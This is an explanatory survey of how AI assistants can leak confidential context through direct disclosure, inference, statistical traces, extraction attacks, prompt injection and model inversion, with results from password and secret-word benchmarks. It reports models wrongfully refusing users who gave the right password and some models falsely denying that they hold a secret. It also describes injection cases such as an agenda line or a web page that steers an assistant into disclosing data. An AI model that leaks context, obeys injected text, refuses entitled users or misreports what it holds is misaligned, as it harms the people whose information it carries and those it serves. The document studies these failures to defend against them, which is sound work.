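# Confidentiality of earlier context in multi-party and memory-enabled assistants

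## What an assistant's context holds and who may see it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot is a program built around a large language model, a neural network that continues text. For every answer, the program assembles text, called the *context*, and passes it to the model. Some of the context comes from the person asking and some from the company that deploys the assistant. The rest may come from other people in the same chat, from documents and mailboxes, or from notes that the assistant stored weeks ago. Confidentiality becomes a problem when the *audience* of an answer, meaning everyone who can read it, includes someone who is not entitled to see all of the context.

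For example, Hanna might tell an office assistant in a private conversation that she has a hospital appointment on Thursday and ask it to move her meetings. The appointment is also in her calendar. A colleague then asks the assistant why Hanna is away on Thursday, in a team group chat where nine people will read the reply. The assistant has the true answer in its context.

### One sequence of text

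A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The program draws one, adds it to the end and runs the model again until the answer is complete. If x is the context and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

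Every factor in the reply's probability is conditioned on the context x. A program can check a reader's rights before it adds Hanna's appointment to x. Once the appointment is there, it is no longer a separate record with its own access check, and it can shift the probability of any word in the reply. The shift is probably large when the question is about Thursday and tiny when it is about the printer. In computer security, a guarantee that the shift is zero for everything an unauthorised observer can see is called non-interference.

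A chat template joins the pieces of the context into one sequence and labels each with a role, such as "system" for the deploying company's instructions or "user" for what a person types. These labels are also tokens in the sequence. Training makes a model tend to treat text under the system label as more authoritative, but this tendency does not enforce access the way a file server does when it checks a user's name against an access list before sending any data.

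In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and had them write a story. A second model then picked which of two stories belonged to the word, with 50% expected by chance. For DeepSeek V3.2, it picked correctly 78% of the time when the word was in the system prompt and 94% when it was in the user's message. In this test, putting the word in the system prompt reduced its detectable influence on the story but did not eliminate it.

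Speaker names are even weaker. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in their review of 58 studies, *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, that standard chat templates have a single "user" role for all human input. In a group chat, the developer has to mark the speakers some other way, typically by writing a name in front of each message. The names help the model follow the conversation, but they don't protect Hanna's messages from Joel's questions. Unless the program filters what Joel types, he can also write "Hanna:" in front of his own text.

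### Whose material it is

Six kinds of material commonly enter the context, and they differ in who controls them and who ought to see them.

| Material | Owner | Proper audience | Who might wrongly receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt: the deployer's standing instructions | The company or developer that deploys the assistant | Its own staff | Users and competitors |
| Earlier turns of the conversation | The people who took part | Those same people | Someone who joins the chat later |
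| Other users' messages | Whoever wrote them | The people they wrote to | Users of another chat that the same assistant serves |
| Passages from a retrieval store, a collection the program searches | The author, or the organisation that keeps the documents | People with permission to open the document | Chat members without that permission |
| Tool results, such as calendar entries, emails or web pages | The holder of the connected account or the sender; for web pages, the publisher | The account holder and those they share with | Everyone in the chat where the account holder asks |
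| Stored memories | The account holder, sometimes alongside an employer | The account holder, for purposes the fact belongs to | Colleagues in a group, or the recipient of an email the assistant drafts |

The column of owners leaves out the person the information is about. Chen and colleagues use *non-user* for someone who never operates the assistant but whose information passes through it. Hanna could be one. When people add Copilot to a group chat in Teams, Microsoft bases each answer on the data of whoever asked, including their other chats. If Hanna told her manager about the hospital in a private Teams chat and the manager asks the question, Copilot can take the appointment from that chat. Microsoft shows the asker a preview when a reply draws on sources that others in the chat cannot open, but the manager then approves the disclosure and Hanna has no say.

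### How memory features work

Persistent memory makes all this harder to keep track of, because it brings in text from conversations that the user may have forgotten. In the first of two basic designs, the program keeps a written profile of the user and inserts it into each new conversation. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the result as p = [M ‖ q], where M is the set of stored statements, q is the user's new query and ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. The paper reports that in many deployed assistants, M is the whole set of memories, whatever the question. Its evidence comes partly from system prompts that outsiders extracted, so it may be some months behind the products.

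The second design is a search tool. The model searches past conversations, and the program adds the matching passages to the context. Only facts that a search finds enter the context, which reduces the exposure but doesn't remove it. For example, a query about Hanna's Thursday would find the appointment.

*The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) described Claude as having a daily summary of a few paragraphs that went into every conversation and a tool for searching the full history. Anthropic has since moved most users to a newer system. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves memories as separate topics during the conversation, and the daily summary remains only as a legacy version on Enterprise plans. Paying users can still use the search tool.

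By default, Claude stores no memories about health, so it would not store one about Hanna's appointment unless she had switched sensitive topics on. Chat search could still find the conversation in which she mentioned it. The search covers all of a user's chats outside projects, which are workspaces with their own separate memory, and Anthropic lists no exception for health. To keep a conversation out of later searches, a user has to use an incognito chat.

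ChatGPT's memory began as a list that users could read item by item. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how the company introduced "saved memories", mostly notes that the user had asked for, in April 2024, added a background process that drew on past chats without any request in April 2025, and released a more capable version in June 2026. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that memory can now draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT searches for such material only when it is likely to improve an answer. The user can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI warns that the summary leaves things out and that the sources listed under an answer may be incomplete. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to a fact but leaves the original source in place, so it works more like a confidentiality instruction,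 which asks the model to hold something back, than like deletion.

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from.

Memories also involve people other than the account holder. With its connected apps, Gemini can draw on Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Photos, and Google promises insights about "your relationships, and people in your world". Those people have no settings page where they can correct or remove what Gemini has about them. In workplaces, Microsoft keeps the memories of Microsoft 365 Copilot in a hidden folder of the employee's mailbox, where the employer's administrators can search and delete them. If Copilot retains something about Hanna's hospital visit, her employer's IT department can find it. Administrators cannot restrict what kinds of information Copilot remembers, and the audit log does not record memory actions.

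### Contextual integrity

Sorting facts into public and private, and having the assistant withhold the private ones, works badly even for one appointment. If Hanna's Thursday appointment counts as private, the assistant cannot tell her manager why that day needs cover, though Hanna may want it to. If it counts as public because she mentioned it to two friends at lunch, the assistant is free to tell the whole team.

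Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech developed an alternative called *contextual integrity*, in which privacy depends on how information moves rather than whether it is secret. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it conforms to the legitimate norms of its setting, such as health care, education or the workplace. A description of a flow is ambiguous unless it specifies five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as the subject's consent, confidentiality or a legal requirement.

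When Hanna asked the assistant to move her meetings, she was both subject and sender, the assistant was the recipient, the type of information was a medical appointment, and the condition was that the assistant use it to rearrange her week. A reply in the group chat that mentions the appointment keeps the subject and the type, but the sender is now the assistant, the recipients are nine colleagues, and the condition no longer applies. The fact itself is no more sensitive than before. The assistant could instead say "Hanna is out on Thursday", which changes the type of information to one that most offices share freely.

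Nissenbaum makes the same point about cameras in public places. People there can see who passes by, but they cannot see who watches the recording. Defenders of the cameras correctly say that any passer-by could have seen the person anyway, but this argument overlooks that difference, as does a division into public and private.

Nissenbaum's approach has limits, some of which she raises herself. It starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, and critics can reply that norms become established because they suit the powerful. If managers in an office customarily announced everybody's sick leave, the approach would favour that practice, at least at first. In other cases there may be no norm to start from. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context*, call this a *lacuna* and ask the evaluator to weigh the interests, moral principles and purposes at stake. Much of what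 assistants do arguably falls into this category, since offices have old customs about what a secretary may repeat but hardly any about software that takes part in both private and group conversations.

The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add the use of information as a sixth element, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. Memory makes the case stronger. Suppose someone asks the assistant who should lead a new project, and it passes over Hanna because of her hospital visits. That decision harms her even though nobody has learned of the visits.

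### Ways for the appointment to get out

The most obvious failure is *direct disclosure*, in which the assistant states the protected information. Both "Hanna is at the hospital" and the paraphrase "she's seeing a specialist" count.

*Inferential leakage* occurs when an assistant doesn't state confidential information but says enough for others to infer it. If the assistant replies that it can't discuss Hanna's health, or wishes her a quick recovery, the team can infer that she has a health problem. Separate statements can also reveal confidential information when combined. Nissenbaum retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest remarks that his first penitent confessed to a murder. A man then greets the priest warmly and reveals that he was that penitent. The assistant could similarly disclose Hanna's visit to the eye clinic by telling one colleague that she will be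 on Mill Road until noon and another that the clinic is the only thing on Mill Road.

Trying to hide a fact can also give it away. When Holtzman and West told models to avoid every association with a secret word, most wrote about things so unlike it that the avoidance became detectable. One model hiding the word "patience" wrote about a man who hurls a plate at a wall and drives off too fast. An office assistant that explains everyone's absences except Hanna's reveals in much the same way that it is avoiding the subject.

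*Statistical leakage* may be undetectable in any single answer. The appointment slightly alters the length, layout or wording of replies about other things, such as the lunch order, and the pattern appears only when someone analyses many outputs, often with a decoder, a second model trained to infer the hidden fact from such traces. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder against Claude Opus 4.6 to infer facts about users, including health conditions and financial events, from routine answers. Its advantage (the rate of true detections minus the rate of false alarms) was 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a judge model that only looked for the fact in the text. An advantage of 0.319 is far from certainty, so an eavesdropper would get only a hint about Hanna's health. Contextual integrity hardly applies to this kind of leak.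 Nissenbaum concedes that data with no evident meaning, such as mouse clicks, fall outside its norms altogether, and the length of a reply about lunch seems to be data of that sort.

All three can happen unintentionally, whereas an *extraction attack* is a series of inputs designed to make the model output hidden parts of its context. Hanna's colleague might rephrase the question ten times, claim to work in the personnel department, or ask for a translation of everything the assistant has about Thursday.

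*Prompt injection* is text in a message, web page or document that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, so an attacker can use it without talking to the assistant. Suppose someone adds a line to the agenda for Thursday's meeting, telling any assistant that opens it to give the reason for each absence. When a colleague who doesn't know about the line asks for a summary of the agenda, the model receives the line in the same sequence as everything else and may act on it. Paul did this with a web page, which led Claude to send Paul's own name, employer and home town to an outside server. The leak can also be hidden. Fairoze and colleagues used injected text to make an assistant encode a Social Security number in a feature of its output that they had chosen beforehand, then recovered the number from replies in which it was never written out.

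## Theory of how an answer can reveal a hidden input

If an assistant's ordinary answers vary with what is in its context, an attacker can learn about that context without planting instructions in an agenda. To test whether the answers vary in this way, Fairoze and colleagues define a guessing game between an attacker and a challenger, who runs the assistant. The attacker tries to answer one yes-or-no question (a *predicate*) about the context, such as whether it contains a hospital appointment.

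1. The challenger draws a model and, independently, a context c. The predicate φ(c) is 1 if c contains an appointment and 0 if it doesn't.
2. The attacker picks a prompt from an allowed set, and the challenger returns the model's answer to it, given c. They repeat this k times.
3. The attacker guesses 0 or 1 and wins if the guess equals φ(c).

The game mostly measures direct disclosure if the allowed set includes "Does Hanna have an appointment?" If the set includes only requests for things like lunch suggestions, the game measures what the answers reveal when nobody raises the subject.

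The attacker's best strategy begins before the game. They write many contexts of their own, some with an appointment and some without, run the same public model on them, and learn how likely each answer is in either case. During the game they compute, for b = 0 and b = 1,

L(b) = P(r₁ | p₁, b) × P(r₂ | p₂, b) × … × P(rₖ | pₖ, b),

where p₁ is the first prompt and r₁ the answer to it, and choose the b with the larger product. Nobody can tabulate all possible answers, so in practice a trained decoder estimates these probabilities. The attacker sees only text but has to know which model the assistant runs on and roughly what its contexts look like.

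Someone who always guesses "yes" detects every appointment, so the true-positive rate means little by itself. Advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is 0 for that guesser and 1 for a perfect one. Fairoze and colleagues reached an advantage of 0.319 on user memories by flagging 63.8% of the memories that were in the context and 31.9% of those that weren't, so a memory was twice as likely to be flagged if it was in the context. If a decoder did equally well on hospital appointments, and 5% of staff had one in a given week, a flag would raise the probability that Hanna had one from 5% to just under 10%.

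### Leakage in bits

For secrets with more than two values, it is more convenient to count bits. One bit is the information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. A random digit has log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of uncertainty, and N random digits have 3.32 × N. The leakage is the average amount by which seeing the output Y reduces uncertainty about the secret S, known as mutual information:

I(S; Y) = H(S) − H(S | Y),

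where H(S) is the uncertainty before and H(S | Y) the uncertainty after. Fairoze and colleagues report the second quantity, as estimated from their decoder, so 3.32 × N means no leakage and 0 means full recovery. A better decoder might bring the figure down further.

Suppose a developer tells a model to protect the digit 7, and the model overdoes it. When a user asks for a random digit, it draws evenly from the other nine. Each answer then rules out one candidate, unless it repeats an earlier answer. A wrong candidate, such as 3, survives a single answer with probability 8/9 and n answers with probability (8/9)ⁿ. There are nine wrong candidates, and the right one always survives, so the average number left is

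1 + 9 × (8/9)ⁿ.

After 10 answers this is 1 + 9 × 0.308 ≈ 3.8. An observer who picks one of the remaining candidates at random is right 29% of the time, compared with 10% at the start.

To be certain, the observer has to see all nine other digits. When j of them are still missing, the next answer is a new one with probability j/9, which takes 9/j answers on average. Adding up the waits gives

9/9 + 9/8 + 9/7 + … + 9/1 ≈ 25.5,

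so about 25 answers identify the digit. The calculation in bits agrees fairly well. One answer carries log₂ 10 − log₂ 9 ≈ 0.152 bits, and 3.32 / 0.152 ≈ 22. The real number is a little higher because later answers often repeat digits that the observer has already seen.

A model that ignores the secret and draws each answer evenly from all ten digits leaks exactly 0 bits. Any sequence of n answers has probability (1/10)ⁿ whichever digit is the secret, so after a thousand answers the observer still has ten equally likely candidates. Because about one answer in ten is a 7, a transcript check for the protected digit would fail this model and pass the model that gives the digit away. A filter that deleted every 7 from this model's answers would make it leak the secret too.

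Fairoze and colleagues call the avoidance *suppression* and measure it as 1 − P(secret)/P(chance), where P(secret) is how often the model outputs the protected value and P(chance) is how often it would do so by chance. The model that avoids 7 scores 1, and the one that ignores the secret scores 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored close to 1 in their experiments.

### Non-interference

The model that ignores its secret has a property that Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined for computers with several users. One group of users is *non-interfering* with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second can see. To state this exactly, let w be any sequence of commands from all users, and let w∖G be the same sequence without the commands of group G. Then G does not interfere with group G′ if

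out(w, u) = out(w∖G, u)

for every w and every user u in G′, where out(w, u) is what the machine shows u after the sequence. If Hanna is in G and her colleague in G′, the colleague's screen has to look just as it would if Hanna had never typed anything.

Their machine is deterministic, while a language model's answers vary by chance. The natural counterpart is to require equal probabilities, for every question q, answer y and pair of secrets s and s′:

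P(y | q, s) = P(y | q, s′).

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) establishes a probabilistic version of noninterference for AI agents. This relies on the program around the model to label data, track the labels and block forbidden flows. Goguen and Meseguer excluded the problem of people inferring forbidden facts from permitted ones, as in the example of the eye clinic on Mill Road.

A confidentiality instruction can't provide non-interference because it is only more text in the sequence, like the role labels. With an instruction i, the model computes P(y | i, s, q), so s is still an input. Training can weaken the dependence on s, but no step in the computation sets it to zero.

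For transformers, the architecture behind most language models, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different internal states. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the result to the output probabilities. "Almost surely" refers to the random numbers from which training starts. The proofs also assume smooth functions and exact arithmetic, whereas real models round their numbers, so two different prompts could produce identical results. Under these assumptions, no wording of the instruction can make the output probabilities equal for a context with an appointment on Thursday and one with an appointment on Friday, because the two are different prompts.

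If the program never puts the appointment into the context, and nothing else in the context depends on it, the answer can't depend on it either, so non-interference holds. A line reading "one calendar entry hidden" would break the second condition. Systems that check access before the model reads anything aim to achieve non-interference this way.

The alternative is to keep the secret in the context and ensure that the outputs don't depend on it. Ordinary code could draw a random digit, and a fixed template could report an absence as "out on Thursday" whatever the reason. Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models to emit a protected value at exactly the chance rate when the set of possible values is small. They don't know how to do this for free text, where nobody can list all the possible values.

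### Can a dependence be too small to exploit?

The theorem proves that the probabilities differ, but the difference could be in the tenth decimal place. Some evidence supports this objection. Fairoze and colleagues detected no leakage from open-ended prompts in their main experiment, and two of their eight models stayed at chance for secrets of four digits or more.

How much protection a small dependence gives is a matter of how many questions the attacker can ask. According to Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, an attacker who accepts an error probability of ε needs about

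log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, where I is the leakage per query in bits. As a strict minimum the formula can't be right, because a single answer that reveals everything is enough for any ε. For weak signals, though, the scaling is sound, and halving the leakage roughly doubles the number of queries. In their attacks on seven models, which included attempts to extract system prompts, the attacker needed about a thousand queries when only the answer text was visible. Access to token probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and seeing the model's full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. The inverse relation held only for attacks that adapted each query to earlier answers.

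If the model in the digit example emits the protected digit 9% of the time rather than never, each answer carries about 0.0008 bits, and an observer needs at least 4,000 answers to identify the digit. After about 10,000 answers, guessing the digit that has appeared least often is right about 95% of the time. A colleague who can ask ten questions learns almost nothing, so a limit on queries is a real defence here. It does less against someone who collects answers automatically from an assistant that remembers the same fact for years.

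Hu and colleagues show what a large sample can do. If s* is the true system prompt, the average penalty for predicting the model's outputs with another prompt s is

L(s) = constant + D(s*, s),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when s is the true prompt and, by the theorem, positive for every other prompt. With unlimited outputs, then, the true prompt always wins. With 10,000 number sequences from a model whose system prompt expressed love for a certain animal, their method recovered prompts naming the animal in 18 of 20 runs. A search that relied on GPT-5.4-mini to propose prompts, without access to the model's internals, failed in all 20. The successful method does need the model's weights, and the hidden prompt told the model to let its love for the animal into its answers. The experiment therefore supports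 the claim that unrelated text can carry a recoverable trace, but it doesn't test a model that is trying to keep quiet.

### How small risks accumulate

Direct disclosure accumulates differently from statistical leakage, since one slip is enough. If each answer discloses the secret with probability p, independently of the others, then all n answers keep it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one disclosure is

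1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Risk per answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Independence is a strong assumption. A model might always disclose 1% of secrets, perhaps because of how their owners worded them, and never disclose the rest. Its average risk per answer is also 1%, but asking about the same secret a hundred times leaves the risk at 1%. An attacker who learns from each refusal, however, can raise p as they go, in which case the formula underestimates the risk. The formula also doesn't cover facts that are harmless in separate sessions but revealing together.

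### Helping with a private fact

Complete non-interference would often make an assistant useless. Suppose Hanna is busy on half of all days, and a colleague asks whether she can meet on Thursday. The assistant answers "busy" with probability t when she is busy and f when she is free. Its answer is correct with probability

½ + (t − f)/2.

By the guessing game's definition, a colleague who believes the answer has an advantage of t − f in guessing whether Hanna is busy. This difference measures both how useful the answer is and how much it leaks. The advantage is 1 if the assistant is always right and 0 if it satisfies non-interference, because then t = f and the answer is no better than a coin toss.

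A helpful assistant therefore has to reveal something about a private fact whenever the best answer for somebody else depends on it, but it doesn't have to reveal everything. *AgentSecBench* (2026) draws on work in computer security that allows for explicitly permitted information flows. The developer chooses what may be revealed about a secret s, say g(s) = "busy" or "free", and requires equal output probabilities for any two secrets with the same g(s). A hospital visit and a job interview both count as "busy", so the assistant must be equally likely to give any particular answer in either case. The conflict doesn't arise in a conversation that only Hanna can read.

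### Language model inversion

*Language model inversion* tries to recover the text of an unknown prompt from the model's output, without a list of candidates like the ten available to the observer of the random digits. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the problem and began with next-token probabilities. These hold far more information than the text does, since Llama 2 computes 32,000 of them for every token that a reader sees. In an experiment with 100 Wikipedia passages, replacing one word with a synonym still affected the probabilities many tokens later, mostly those of unlikely tokens.

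The group trained a second model on pairs of prompts and probability lists. It recovered 27% of unseen prompts to Llama 2 exactly, though none was longer than 64 tokens. It recovered names poorly, and reconstructed a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as one about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. This is an important weakness in the attack, since the name is often the secret. A version given only text recovered no prompts exactly. Services that hide the probabilities may still let developers make a chosen token more likely, and an attacker can work out that token's original probability by testing how large an increase makes it the most likely one.

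*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities from many successive steps, because part of a prompt may influence the answer only later. Other methods work from text alone. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) uses answers to ordinary questions, and *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024) needs fewer answers and no training. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write backwards, predicting each token from the ones after it.

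| Method | What the attacker needs | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | All token probabilities at one step | 27% of prompts to Llama 2 exactly |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities of a few thousand tokens at each of many steps | 51% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, 33% for Llama 3 Instruct |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 64 text answers | Prompts close in meaning, often not in wording |
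| Li and Klabjan | Five text answers | One reconstructed prompt |
| Suhail and colleagues | One text answer | Several prompts that would produce similar answers |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | The model's internal states at every position | The exact prompt |

Suhail and colleagues stress that many prompts can lead to the same answer. This is consistent with the theorem that different prompts give different probabilities, because an answer is a single draw from those probabilities. For example, "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city has the Eiffel Tower?" can both produce "Paris", and no decoder can determine from that word alone which question the user asked.

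A model's internal states remove the ambiguity about its input. Nikolaou and colleagues try candidate tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed state, then repeat this for each later position in the prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) treats the same task as having a single correct solution that is only difficult to compute efficiently. Hanna's colleagues can't see these states from a group chat, but an intruder at the company that runs the model might.

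## Experiments with a planted secret

A reader of an assistant's answers usually can't tell whether they leak confidential context, because only the context's owner knows what it held. Researchers therefore plant a secret themselves. They put a password, word or number into the context, tell the model to keep it confidential and examine what the model writes. Searching the output for the secret shows whether the model states it. Asking a reader to guess the secret shows whether the text hints at it, and training a decoder on thousands of answers shows whether the outputs depend on the secret at all. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Claude Opus 4.6 refused every direct request for a secret number, but a reader could often identify the secret word behind its stories, and a decoder recovered every two-digit number in one test.

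### The password games of 2023 and 2024

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game in which GPT-3.5 Turbo guarded each player's bank account. Players wrote instructions meant to make the model output "access granted" only in reply to a secret access code, and other players tried to break in. The game produced 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences. Many defenders had written the code into their instructions, so attackers learned to extract the instructions first and then enter the code. When Toyer and colleagues replayed successful attacks against other models of the time, GPT-4 resisted them best. The Llama 2 chat models often refused the attacker but revealed part of the hidden text in a helpful explanation, while Claude 2 tended to reject the correct code too.

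*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest held at a conference on machine-learning security. Each team had to protect a six-character string in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, and could add filters that altered the output. The organisers threw out defences that made the model useless for other tasks, which left 44. Attackers broke all 44 at least once, although only 4% of their 137,063 chats succeeded. Each attempt had a small chance of success, but attackers made many attempts and learned from their failures. For example, when all three winning defences placed fake secrets beside the real one, attackers collected the fakes and told the model to ignore them.

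### Release only on a correct password

An office assistant has to protect confidential information without refusing the people who are entitled to it. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces PasswordEval, a benchmark that tests both duties. GPT-4o generated its 500 scenarios. In each, the system prompt contains a password and a piece of confidential information, such as a dish's secret ingredient. One user supplies the password and another doesn't. A program then searches the output for the exact strings.

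Wrongful disclosure means the assistant reveals the information or the password to a user who never gave the password. Wrongful refusal means it withholds the information from a user who gave the password. Sam and colleagues tested for both errors using plain requests and a fixed jailbreak template, which wraps the request in arguments for ignoring the rules.

| Model | Wrongful disclosure, plain | Wrongful disclosure, template | Wrongful refusal, plain | Wrongful refusal, template |
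|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 16.6% | 62.2% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 0% | 17.6% | 64.2% |
| o3 | 0% | 0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 59.6% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.6% | 49.4% | 41.6% | 27.2% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 5.6% | 85.0% | 7.4% | 10.0% |

Under the template, GPT-4o and o4-mini kept every secret but refused more than 60% of users who had the right password. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept serving users with the password but disclosed the secret to most users without it. Each model would look nearly perfect in a test that measured only its leaks or only its refusals of entitled users. The template didn't affect o3, but even that model failed 36% of entitled users when their requests included a string of characters optimised by an automatic attack.

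The refusal figures are probably somewhat too high, because an answer counts as a failure if it gives the information in other words, repeats the password or exceeds the limit of 100 tokens (400 for reasoning models). Exact matching also misses paraphrased disclosures, so the disclosure figures may be too low. The researchers optimised their automatic attacks against Llama 3 8B and then reused them on the other models, so the attacks were a mild test of those models.

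Some small models mainly leaked the password. Qwen 3 4B revealed it to 36% of the people who hadn't supplied it and the information itself to only 1.6%, but someone who learns the password can use it in the next message. In a harder version of the test, a user had to give between two and ten passwords in the right order, and the impostor got just one slightly wrong. Most models did worse as the number of passwords grew.

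### Newer models

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Sam and colleagues concluded that frontier models were poorly suited to handling confidential information, but later results are much better than that suggests, at least on wrongful disclosure. OpenAI (2025) ran its own password test, which builds on Tensor Trust, on Anthropic's models, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 matched o3 with a perfect score. But OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that the fast version of GPT-5 had regressed on its tests of instruction conflicts, including one in which a malicious user tries to extract a secret from the system prompt.

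Some older attacks still worked in 2026. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5-Mini withstood 86% of attacks from Tensor Trust when the instructions were in the system message and 76% when they were in the developer message. Extra training against an automated attacker, partly on tasks with a secret PIN, raised these rates to 94% and 91%. The model might have improved by refusing anything that mentions a password, so Guo and colleagues also tested harmless versions in which it was free to reveal the code. Its score on these was 91% before the extra training and 90% after.

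The largest current models do even better. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's robustness in such tests at 99.99%. These tests cover all attempts by a user to override higher-priority instructions, so neither figure measures how often the models disclose secrets. If the same rates applied to secrets and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts would be about 39% against Sol and 10% against Astra.

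In their experiments of April 2026, Fairoze and colleagues first gave eight commercial models a secret number, told them to keep it private, and asked for it directly. They tried four different secrets on each model, with five increasingly aggressive requests for each secret, and all 160 requests failed. Some models admitted that they had confidential instructions, and others falsely denied having a secret. With only 20 requests per model, the result is compatible with a disclosure rate of up to about 14% for any one of them, but together with the company tests it is fairly strong evidence that current models refuse plain requests.

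### Secrets in the reasoning

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this text often contains the secret even when the answer doesn't. In PasswordEval, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never disclosed anything in response to a plain request, but the summaries of its reasoning, which developers receive through Google's interface, often contained the password. In one case the user had forgotten the password for a campfire story, and the summary included both the story's title and the password in its explanation of why the user couldn't have them.

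Turning reasoning on didn't reliably improve the answers either. Scores rose slightly for users with the right password, but Qwen 3 8B's score for users without that password fell by more than seven points. Reasoning models did best in OpenAI's tests. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI compared strong models with one another, while Sam and colleagues compared mostly smaller models with and without reasoning.

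The secret turns up in the reasoning because a model that has to compare what the user typed with a stored password tends to write down both. Claude Opus 4 named the password three times in its reasoning about a trick request for a poem, then refused correctly. If the product shows that reasoning to the person asking, or stores it in a log that others can open, the password leaks despite the refusal.

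The habit can also appear in the answer. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asked Claude Opus 4 to repeat its instructions. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the trick and concluded that it must not reveal the password. It then answered that the user's input did not match the password, which it quoted in full. A monitor that checked only whether the model had noticed the attack would have missed the leak.

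### A secret word and a story

None of the stories that Holtzman and West collected contains the secret word, so a string search would have found no leaks from any model. To detect hints, they used a two-choice test in which a model, normally the one that had written the stories, guessed between two of them. The 15 secret words ranged from "lighthouse" and "violin" to "justice" and "invoice". Every pair of stories appeared in both orders because guessers often favour whichever comes first. In a separate test, the guesser read one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the word.

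| Writer | "Don't reveal" | "Don't reveal", random nouns | "Actively hide" | Word named within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 66% | 27% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 63% | 25% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 70% | 47% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 60% | 26% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 64% | – | 30% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | – | 21% | 0 of 30 |
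| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 41% | 9% | 1 of 30 |

The percentages show how often the choice was correct, and random guessing would give 50%. In some stories, the secret is easy to recognize without a test. When its secret was "lighthouse", for example, Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens.

The 79% calls for some caution because Holtzman and West picked the 15 words by hand, and words like "lighthouse" and "violin" suggest a setting more readily than most. With nouns drawn at random from a frequency list, the rates for the same models fell to between 60% and 70%. The significance tests also overstate the certainty, because they treat the 420 judgements per model as independent when they come from only 15 stories (105 pairs, each with two target words and two orders). Still, four models stayed above chance with hand-picked words, random nouns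 and words the models chose themselves, so their results are unlikely to be due to luck.

The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Holtzman and West interpret scores below 50% as an inverted signal and conclude that all seven models leak. GPT-5.4 scored below 50% with each set of words, but DeepSeek scored exactly 50% when reading the same GPT-5.4 stories. With so few stories, a score of 42% or 45% may be due to chance.

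When the prompt gave the word without asking for secrecy, the guesser was right 97% to 100% of the time for Llama 4, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4. Adding "Don't reveal" lowered this rate by 20 to 27 percentage points for the first three and by far more for GPT-5.4. For Opus, the rate was 78% with or without the instruction.

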